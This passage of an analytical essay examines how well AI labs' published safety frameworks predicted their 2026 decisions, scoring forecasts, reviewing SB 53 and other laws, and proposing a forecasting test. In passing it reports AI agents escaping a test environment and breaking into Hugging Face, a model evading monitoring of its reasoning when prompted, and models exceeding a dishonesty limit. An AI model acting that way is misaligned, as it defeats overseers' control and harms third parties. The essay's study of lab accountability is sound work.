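Karnofsky answers that his hopes for such policies never depended on the commitments being "ironclad". In the same post, he explains that he wanted voluntary practices to become a minimum for regulation if governments proved willing to act. If they didn't, he thought these practices might be the best anyone could get.

Under the five outcome codes, the pause commitment was "revised before it was tested". Anthropic never publicly concluded that a model required safeguards it couldn't provide, so the commitment never required it to pause. It changed the rule openly. But the critics are right that the company let people rely on a firmer commitment than the one it had written. It opened the 2025 policy by calling it a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but put the exception that undid this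 commitment in a footnote. GovAI, which mostly supports the rewrite, agrees that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. The footnote was more useful to a forecaster than the opening, because it stated the reason Anthropic gave 16 months later for dropping the rule.

### The pressure to find that a model isn't dangerous

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement about risk. If the company found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, the policy could require a slowdown that would badly damage the business while rivals carried on. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky describes similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

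The account is credible, partly because it embarrasses the company, but it also helps Karnofsky defend the removal of the rule he blames. The finding on Opus 4.6 shows how such pressure could work. When a decision rests on the opinions of 16 employees and one answer would be very expensive for their employer, the pressure could change the outcome by making a few of them slightly more doubtful than they would otherwise have been, without anyone falsifying a test score. METR's review doesn't show that this happened.

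If Karnofsky is right, the more a lab would lose by applying the safeguard in a strict if-then commitment, the less likely it is to admit that the condition has been met. This complicates forecasts, since a lab may appear to comply fully with its commitment while never acknowledging that the condition has been met.

If his account is right, Anthropic should have become more willing to announce that it had reached the threshold once it no longer had to pause there. This happened within nine months.

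### Anthropic reaches the threshold

After the rewrite, Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold twice more. In April it clarified that a doubling of progress meant a doubling in the growth of AI capabilities, not in the productivity of its researchers. In July it made the threshold harder to cross by requiring overall progress to speed up. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools only brought it back to normal, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, even though AI would account for half of all progress.

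METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the July revision took effect. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the case was close. Anthropic had written that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the company's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

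METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that this model probably hadn't met the threshold but that the assessment was uncertain.

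So Anthropic announced the threshold early, based on a forecast, when it could still have argued that no existing model had crossed it. That fits Karnofsky's account well. But METR's review had just made a denial harder to defend, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows. Outsiders also can't easily check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

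By then, announcing that it had reached the threshold also required little more of Anthropic, because it had already started on the measures listed for that point in its July policy. One is an internal team or system that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached a version of this goal, limited to filters for chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October. It had set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed only "moderate confidence" of success. OpenAI likewise confirmed that Astra was Critical only when it had the safeguards ready.

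Under the 2025 policy, the announcement would have been very expensive, because Anthropic would have needed security against state-level attackers before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. The doubt about Mythos 5.2 might have been enough to trigger this requirement, since the policy treated a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise. Anthropic had changed the rule less than nine months before it would have applied.

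On 30 November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's steps as voluntary. He wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", though the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The July version of Anthropic's policy was still in force when the company updated its policy page on 2 December, so the pause didn't come with a new rule.

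Anyone who concluded in February that Anthropic would no longer hold models back was wrong about Mythos Preview in April and again in November. The old text was a better guide to when the company would pause, but it would have led readers to expect the company to stop training as well.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added its own exception, which lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

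These conditions make OpenAI's exception stricter than the one in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, and the duty to announce any use of it is especially helpful to outsiders. OpenAI didn't invoke the exception in any of the release decisions discussed earlier. With GPT-5.3-Codex it said instead that its wording was ambiguous, and with Astra it applied the halting rule to one workload at a time. Anthropic doesn't appear to have used its exception either.

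To invoke an exception that lets it relax its safety rules because of a rival's conduct, a lab must state that the rival is behaving dangerously and that it will lower its own standards in response. Reinterpreting a rule attracts less attention, and rewriting the whole policy lets the company present the change as part of a larger improvement. Forecasters should therefore put a low probability on a lab formally invoking the exception. It is more useful as a sign of which rules the company considers negotiable.

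In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI committed to testing models after fine-tuning them for a particular kind of misuse, which means giving them extra training of the sort an attacker might use. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the 2025 rewrite no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and that OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this. OpenAI did announce that it had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework.

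Leaving a change like this off the list does more harm to forecasts than announcing a weaker rule, because anyone who relied on the list would have gone on expecting the tests. Readers have to compare the full texts themselves, which labs could make easier by publishing marked-up copies. Anthropic does this for most of its revisions, but for the February 2026 rewrite, where readers most needed a marked-up copy, its policy page lists none.

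### Revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI had a good opportunity to remove its limit on dishonesty in December 2025. By then it had released two models with scores above the limit, and a third had passed by a single percentage point. But it kept the limit when it updated the framework on 30 December, and removed the number only six months later, after its scores had improved.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from a company that rewrites its rules to avoid breaking them. One explanation is that xAI had little to gain from deleting the limit, which had never delayed anything. The company had broken it twice and released both models on schedule. A lab has the most reason to revise a rule if it intends to comply with whatever rules are in force. On this view, Anthropic's May 2025 footnote is evidence that its rules are unstable, but also fairly good evidence that it takes them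 seriously.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision both added to the company's commitments and weakened them. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Previously, the company had reviewed such models before external launches. But the revision also removed the names of the company's internal councils. SaferAI's graders found that some other companies' revisions weakened commitments too.

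Google's new rules applied to abilities that its models hadn't clearly reached. Frameworks are supposed to deal with risks early, so this doesn't mean Google was insincere. But a lab gives up little by adding a rule that won't apply for a year or more, so tightening at that stage is weak evidence of what the lab will do later. Anthropic's change of October 2024 is stronger evidence because it affected a model within months.

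### An early forecast

In July 2024, when Anthropic's policy was ten months old, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, who quotes the passage, they reasoned that frontier AI requires billions of dollars from investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety would therefore have to act like any other business to keep their support.

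Hermle and Leicht gave no date or probability for their prediction, so its score depends on how one interprets it. In the table, "will" means 90%, "discarded" has three alternative definitions, and the deadline is December 2026.

| Reading | What happened | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one leading lab drops a central commitment and cites competition | Anthropic did | 0.01 |
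| Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each drop a central rule when it becomes inconvenient | Only Anthropic did | 0.54 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each abandon their whole framework | None did | 0.81 |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 on every row. In the middle row, xAI counts as a miss because it kept its limit while the limit was inconvenient.

The first reading is probably closest to what they meant, and by that reading their prediction was very good. They saw that the industry's economics would matter more than the wording of the policies, just after sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to write more of them. Anthropic also had the strongest reputation for safety of any lab, so its rewrite was harder to predict than the same change at xAI would have been.

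They were less accurate about how labs would behave. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 even though the filters were a burden, and it still has them. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while competing for the lead. After Anthropic's rewrite in February, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since done so, at least in part.

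The reasoning about investors was the least accurate. Anthropic stopped the general release of its new advanced models less than three weeks after amending the prospectus for its share offering, a particularly bad time to upset investors. It may have expected them to prefer a pause to a disaster. Commercial pressure did more to remove written obligations than to prevent caution.

### Signs that a revision is coming

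The cost of a safeguard seems to be the best early sign of whether a developer will keep it. Anthropic wrote that it could implement ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", and it kept them. It moved protection against state-level attackers, which it doubted it could achieve alone, to its recommendations for industry.

| Rule | Burden on the lab | Nearness of the trigger | What the lab did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
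| Anthropic's ASL-3 filters | Manageable | Weeks | Kept the rule |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security against insiders | Heavy | About a week | Narrowed the rule |
| Anthropic's tests for the next safety level | Unfinished research | Under two months | Withdrew the rule |
| Anthropic's pause and state-level security | Very heavy | Under nine months | Withdrew the rule |
| OpenAI's halt for Critical models | Very heavy | Already there | Reinterpreted the rule |
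| xAI's limit on dishonesty | More training | Already past it | Broke the rule, and removed it later |

How a lab changes a commitment depends partly on how much time it has. With months to spare, it can rewrite the rule and consult its board. OpenAI had hardly any time between suspecting that Astra was Critical and having to act. It hadn't finished the new framework it had promised, so it had to work with the old text and read it narrowly. As models improve faster, labs will have less warning, so they will probably reinterpret their commitments more often and make fewer orderly revisions.

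A lab might want to revise a rule because rival companies lack a similar one, but that doesn't help much in predicting which rule it will drop. Nearly every demanding rule lacks an exact counterpart at some competitor, including the rules that labs have kept. An exception that lets the lab relax a rule if rivals don't follow a similar one is a little more informative, since it shows that the lab has already accepted competition as a reason to do so.

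A lab's public complaint about a rule may be the most practical sign that the lab will change it. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold. It repeated this in February and replaced the threshold two weeks later. A forecaster who had taken the first complaint as a warning would have had three months' notice. OpenAI also complained that its rule on misbehaviour safeguards was ambiguous, and in the same note it promised to rewrite the rule. Labs also complain about rules they keep, so this sign will produce some false alarms.

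The earlier starting estimate was a 30% chance that a lab would revise or drop a conditional promise that had become hard to keep before it applied. Anthropic's record suggests a higher figure. It withdrew two of its four rules in the table before they applied, narrowed one and kept one. The sample is small, comes from one company, and includes only rules chosen because something interesting happened to them. Still, 50% seems a better starting estimate if the trigger is less than a year away and the lab doesn't have the safeguard, and perhaps 15% if the safeguard is ready.

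Anthropic's next risk report could test the lower figure. The company published its last one in August 2026 and promises a new one every three to six months, so the next is due by the end of February 2027. If the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out important evidence, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and let the reviewer publish an assessment. METR has already done this kind of work for the company, so the rule should be fairly easy to follow. If Anthropic removed or narrowed the rule before February, that would suggest it is less likely to keep the firmer promises in the same policy.

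## Does government power make the documents better or worse predictors?

Until 2026, a lab that broke its own framework risked criticism but not a fine. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January that year and can make it illegal for a lab to ignore its framework. But Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second, less demanding document for legal purposes and kept their main framework voluntary, so the law may not make them follow the main one more closely. Also in 2026, the federal government intervened in the release of AI models in ways that nobody could have predicted from a lab's policy.

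### What the laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a different safety bill (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and reduces catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

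The Legislature left the thresholds and safeguards to the developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims, and adds that California still needs to strengthen its ability to do so.

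Developers also have to disclose more. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that a large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or at another reasonable interval the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They could cover training and testing that outsiders usually can't see, but they go to the state rather than the public.

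Other governments have taken a similar approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on companies that sign it.

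A duty to comply should make a lab more likely to follow any given clause, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to remove clauses that the company might break. The fine is small. When Gallagher wrote in spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine for one violation was less than half an hour's revenue. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

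### An incident that California's law didn't cover

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. This rule should give forecasters better information about how often labs lose control of their models, but it didn't apply to the best-known case, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A state emergency services official said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

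The rule's scope, like that of labs' frameworks, was hard to predict, and two law firms had summarised it differently. WilmerHale described an incident as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. By that summary, hundreds of agents escaping a test environment would probably count. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described a narrower rule, under which loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The official's statement fits the narrower version.

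Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Two sets of rules at each company

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the Legislature was considering it. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary document. Gallagher, whose employer criticizes the labs, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP. Anthropic defined risk tiers in the compliance framework but attached no binding mitigations to them.

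So a company could pass an audit without outsiders learning much. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass, because it designed the document to be easy to comply with. Even if Anthropic had chosen the RSP as its legal framework, it could still have rewritten the RSP in February, since Gallagher notes that the laws don't stop a company from weakening its commitments.

OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The company designates it as the framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one the EU code requires. It overlaps a good deal with the Preparedness Framework, but the two differ most on points where a forecaster would want a firm rule.

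| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most dangerous cyber models | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Response to such a model | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Don't deploy it until mitigations sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Models that only staff use | Safeguards for Critical models, and some for High ones | In scope only in some cases |
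| Loss of control | No category of its own | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 | A category, but with no tiers set out |

The halting rule is missing from the legal document. OpenAI writes there that if the remaining risk is acceptable, it may approve a model for continued development and internal use. This implies that OpenAI could refuse approval, but it doesn't commit to stopping work if the risk is too high. Its main commitment concerns deployment, but most of the trouble in the summer of 2026 came from models it hadn't deployed.

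Two statements in the legal document would have helped a forecaster. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Someone who read that in May had another reason to expect the company to treat Astra as Critical as early as 7 August. OpenAI also promises to publish a list of material changes, with justifications, within 30 days of an update. If it keeps this promise, readers are less likely to miss a change like the unlisted one that Steven Adler found in 2025.

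### Which document is the better guide?

So far, the voluntary documents have been the better guide to what both companies do with their models. OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework to rate Astra and decide which work to pause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also follows that framework and treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. When OpenAI published the legal document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic's conditions for delaying work and its schedule for risk reports are in the RSP.

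Companies may well break fewer clauses in the legal documents. But a company can usually keep an undemanding clause by doing what it would have done anyway, so reading the clause adds little to a baseline forecast.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a lab keeps one kind of voluntary promise 60% of the time, and readers who hadn't seen the promise would have put the chance of the promised action at 20%. Reading the promise and forecasting 60% improves their average Brier score from 0.40 to 0.24. Now suppose the lab keeps a legal clause 97% of the time, but readers would have said 92% without it. Forecasting 97% improves the score only from 0.032 to 0.029. Readers learn far more from the voluntary promise, even though the lab breaks it much more often.

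The law could still make the voluntary documents more reliable indirectly. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report safety violations, so employees may be more willing to speak up when they see a company ignore a rule. A company might also want to avoid a visible contradiction between its legal and voluntary frameworks. But a legal document also makes the voluntary one easier to neglect or cut, since the company can say it still meets its obligations. The evidence covers less than a year and doesn't show which effect is larger.

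The legal duties may not last, either. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. A forecaster who gives a clause more weight because it is legally binding has to consider how long it will stay binding.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the misbehaviour safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that California would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

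The second accusation, in September, concerned the new legal framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that a company then has to follow them.

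OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and explains in its legal framework how its practices meet specific regulatory requirements. It didn't explain in the reply why the tiers were missing.

How strong the accusation is depends on what OpenAI promised. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it discretion. Elsewhere in the document, it states more firmly that before deployment, models undergo evaluations designed to indicate whether they have reached a new tier, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" at launch, but doesn't explicitly include the tier itself.

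The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because Tier 3 has almost the same definition as Critical. Anyone who knew OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical could work out that it was Tier 3, and could place GPT-5.6 in Tier 2 the same way. OpenAI never set out any tiers for manipulation.

The Midas Project has a real point about loss of control. A model is in Tier 2 if it roughly matches an expert human on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade such monitoring when testers told it to, but OpenAI wrote that the risk might largely be limited to tasks needing less reasoning. A reader can't tell whether Astra belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI could answer that it rates models for AI self-improvement, which overlaps with loss of control, and that it called the other parts of this tier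 system exploratory. But then it had little reason to put the tiers in a legally binding document.

The clause on assessing models against tiers is best coded as untestable, because OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing them. The clause on publishing details is closer to broken, at least for loss of control, though a generous reader could call it reinterpreted. Someone who relied on the legal framework in May would have expected the next system card to include tiers, but none of the next three did.

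### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's main public action against OpenAI since then has rested on other grounds. The state announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentioned a claim or penalty under SB 53 in their reports on the suit. However, the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 in its case.

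The suit is partly about whether the public could rely on what OpenAI published. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Outsiders may never have seen those policies, so this isn't the same as alleging that OpenAI broke its published framework. In the opening of the complaint, Bonta doesn't mention the missing tiers or the rule about halting development.

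He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's culture and its decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. If he is right, OpenAI's assurances made forecasts worse. Someone who believed them in June would have thought a large escape very unlikely, and might have been more surprised than someone who considered only the competitive pressure on the company. But outsiders didn't know how weak the test environment was, so the attack was probably much easier to foresee from inside OpenAI.

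According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures use the same definition, an estimate of the incident rate based on OpenAI's disclosures would have been too low by a factor of about three. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, and the state describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

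OpenAI disputes this account. It says the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The financial risk is hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation, plus any profits from the alleged practices. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000. If the court instead counted every Californian whom OpenAI had misled, the penalties could reach billions.

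A win for California could make labs' documents more accurate or less informative. Companies might check their descriptions of safeguards more carefully before publishing them, which would make the descriptions better evidence. But they might also find it safer to publish less. I expect lawyers would prefer a vague statement like "we take monitoring seriously" to a claim that a prosecutor can test, like "we monitor all agents", unless the law requires the specific claim.

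### Orders from Washington

SB 53 at least starts from the lab's own text, but in June 2026 the federal government acted without reference to any lab's policy. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both cases.

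Nobody could have used the RSP to forecast that Anthropic would withdraw the models. Anthropic had written about what it would do if a model was too dangerous or a rival was reckless, and it had already released these models under its own rules. A company can't commit in advance to a government's decision. The withdrawal therefore doesn't count for or against the RSP, and none of the outcome codes fits it. A researcher who later counted every model Anthropic took off the market could easily credit the policy for this withdrawal by mistake.

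The government's own text was a poor guide too. An executive order that month set out a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result amounts to licensing. The Information reported that as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, whereas outsiders can at least read a lab's published policy and argue about it.

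GPT-5.6 is a harder case for forecasters to interpret. OpenAI rated the models High in cybersecurity, but it had already released GPT-5.4 Thinking with the same rating, so its framework gave little reason to expect a limited start. However, OpenAI has also limited access to models as its own safeguard, as it later did with Astra's cyber functions. Outside observers may not be able to tell such a limit from one the government requested. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the government's request, they might have recorded the staged release of GPT-5.6 as a sign that OpenAI's framework was working.

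Because of the delay, the preview card for GPT-5.6 came out while most people were still waiting for the model, so unlike most model cards, it could be used in a forecast. *GPT-5.6*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, called the card "the best hint" about what was coming.

Since June 2026, anyone forecasting a major American release has had to estimate both what the lab will decide and whether the government will step in. Suppose a reader of OpenAI's documents is 95% sure that the company will release a finished model on schedule, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the government will ask for a delay and get it. The forecast for an on-time release should be 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. The government is now the larger source of doubt, and the lab's documents don't help predict what it will do.

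### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments can also press a lab to give up a published limit. This happened to Anthropic in February 2026 over its usage policy, which restricted customers' use of Claude for weapons and surveillance. But the policy also allowed Anthropic to agree to different limits with selected government customers, so a reader couldn't be sure what Anthropic would refuse the military.

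The Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, publicly refused the day before. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

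Anthropic kept its limits under heavier and more direct pressure than any lab faced in the release decisions discussed earlier. The right code is "kept", although the company stated the two exceptions more clearly during the dispute than it had in its usage policy. The policy gave readers some reason to expect a refusal. Commercial interest alone suggested that the company would give in, although the contract was worth at most about 1% of a year's revenue, and refusing may have helped the company with its staff and some of its customers.

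In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause from the RSP. A forecaster who judged the company only by this decision or only by its refusal to give in to the Pentagon would have been wrong about the other. One difference is that Anthropic could keep its limits on military use by saying no, while keeping the old RSP might have required security that it doubted any company could build alone. This fits the pattern in the release decisions, where labs mostly followed a rule if they already had what it required. It also suggests that labs are more likely to abandon a rule when they don't know how to meet its requirements than when they face a large penalty for following it.

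Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures against the company, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for its public statements. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government may punish a company in this way. If it may, other labs will have a strong reason to keep such limits out of their published policies, and outsiders will have to guess what they are.

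## How can a document's predictive value be measured?

A fair test of a lab's safety document has to collect forecasts before the event, as meteorologists have done for decades when testing weather forecasts. People usually judge the document afterward, when it is easy to believe they would have read it correctly. Forecasts about AI labs are harder to test than weather forecasts because labs can rewrite a rule before it applies, and outsiders often can't see whether they followed it.

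### A test in five steps

The organisers of a test first copy each lab's framework, behaviour specification, latest model card and recent safety posts on a fixed date. Forecasters use only those copies, because the originals can move or change. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. After METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

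A test of predictive value needs to cover more than safety frameworks. OpenAI's blog posts gave better warning that GPT-6.1 Astra would be cancelled than its framework did, so a test that left out the posts would have understated what a reader could know.

The second step is to turn clauses into questions, each with a deadline and a rule for settling it. Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports becomes "Will Anthropic publish a new risk report by 28 February 2027?", with a note that a redacted report counts. OpenAI's halting rule needs a condition: "If OpenAI announces before July 2027 that another model is Critical, will it announce within a week that it has stopped all training of that model?" If the condition is not met, the organisers cancel the question.

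Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them. Until labs do this, the question writers have to decide what evidence counts, and they should record what they added to each clause.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders have much to verify yet. She argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for certifying that a model is safe, but less so for a forecasting test, whose questions can be about what the lab did. For example, outsiders can find out whether OpenAI released a model by a given date without knowing how dangerous it was.

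Some questions should be about decisions the labs are expected to make, whether or not a clause covers them. No clause clearly required Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, so a test built only from clauses would have left out one of the company's biggest decisions of 2026. A question such as "Will Anthropic offer its next flagship model to the general public within a month of announcing it?" would have covered that decision. The organisers should also label each question in advance by how much the lab would lose by following its published document, so that they can score the questions with large losses separately from those with small ones.

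In the third step, forecasters write down their probabilities. Everyone gets the same file of news and past conduct, and a randomly chosen half also get the documents. People who follow AI closely will already know the documents' famous clauses, so good forecasters from other fields would make a cleaner comparison. A simpler version asks the same people for forecasts before and after they read the documents. But people may improve just by thinking about a question again, so some of them should reread the news instead of reading the documents.

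Once the deadlines have passed, two raters code the outcomes separately, without seeing the forecasts. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is a good template. For each item, it shows what OpenAI disclosed next to the rule for awarding the point, so readers can see where they disagree with the scoring. Wang and colleagues refined their scoring rules as disagreements came up, which is sensible in a survey. But in a forecasting test, a rater who adjusts a rule after seeing the outcome can change which forecaster wins. The raters should practise on old episodes first and not change the rules after that.

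Raters should also report how often they agree, corrected for chance. In the White House study, agreement was 76%, and chance alone would have produced about 50%. The corrected score is (0.76 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters would probably agree less often about whether a lab "reinterpreted" a clause, because they would have to decide what the clause originally meant.

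The last step is to compare scores. Each question has a forecast probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Brier score = the average of (p − o)² over all the questions

Skill score = 1 − (document readers' Brier score ÷ baseline forecasters' Brier score)

A skill of 1 means the document readers' forecasts were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than the baseline. A negative skill means reading the document made the forecasts worse.

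### Ten invented clauses

Suppose a lab's safety document has five testable clauses and five vague ones. The lab keeps four of the testable clauses and two of the vague ones, for a total of six out of ten.

| Forecaster | Probability that the lab keeps each clause | Brier score | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0 |
| Literal reader | 95% for all ten | 0.3625 | −0.51 |
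| Selective reader | 80% if testable, 40% if vague | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The literal reader scores badly because of the four failures. Each failure adds 0.95², or 0.9025, to the total, compared with 0.05², or 0.0025, for each kept clause. The total is 3.625, and dividing by ten gives 0.3625.

The selective reader loses 0.04 on each of the four testable clauses that the lab kept and 0.64 on the one it didn't. On the vague clauses, the reader loses 0.36 for each of the two that the lab kept and 0.16 for each of the three it didn't. The total is 2.0, or 0.20 per clause.

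Anyone who gives every clause the same probability can at best match the baseline, because 60% is the true average. The literal reader is 35 points above that average on every clause, which adds 0.35², or 0.1225, to the baseline score of 0.24 and gives 0.3625. A reader can beat the baseline only by distinguishing the promises a lab will keep from those it won't. The test therefore measures whether a document helps people make that distinction, which general trust or distrust of the lab doesn't help them do.

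The selective reader's encouraging result is not evidence that the method works, because someone who already knew the outcomes could have picked its probabilities. The 80% and 40% are the shares of testable and vague clauses that the lab kept. Only new episodes could test whether the distinction between them holds.

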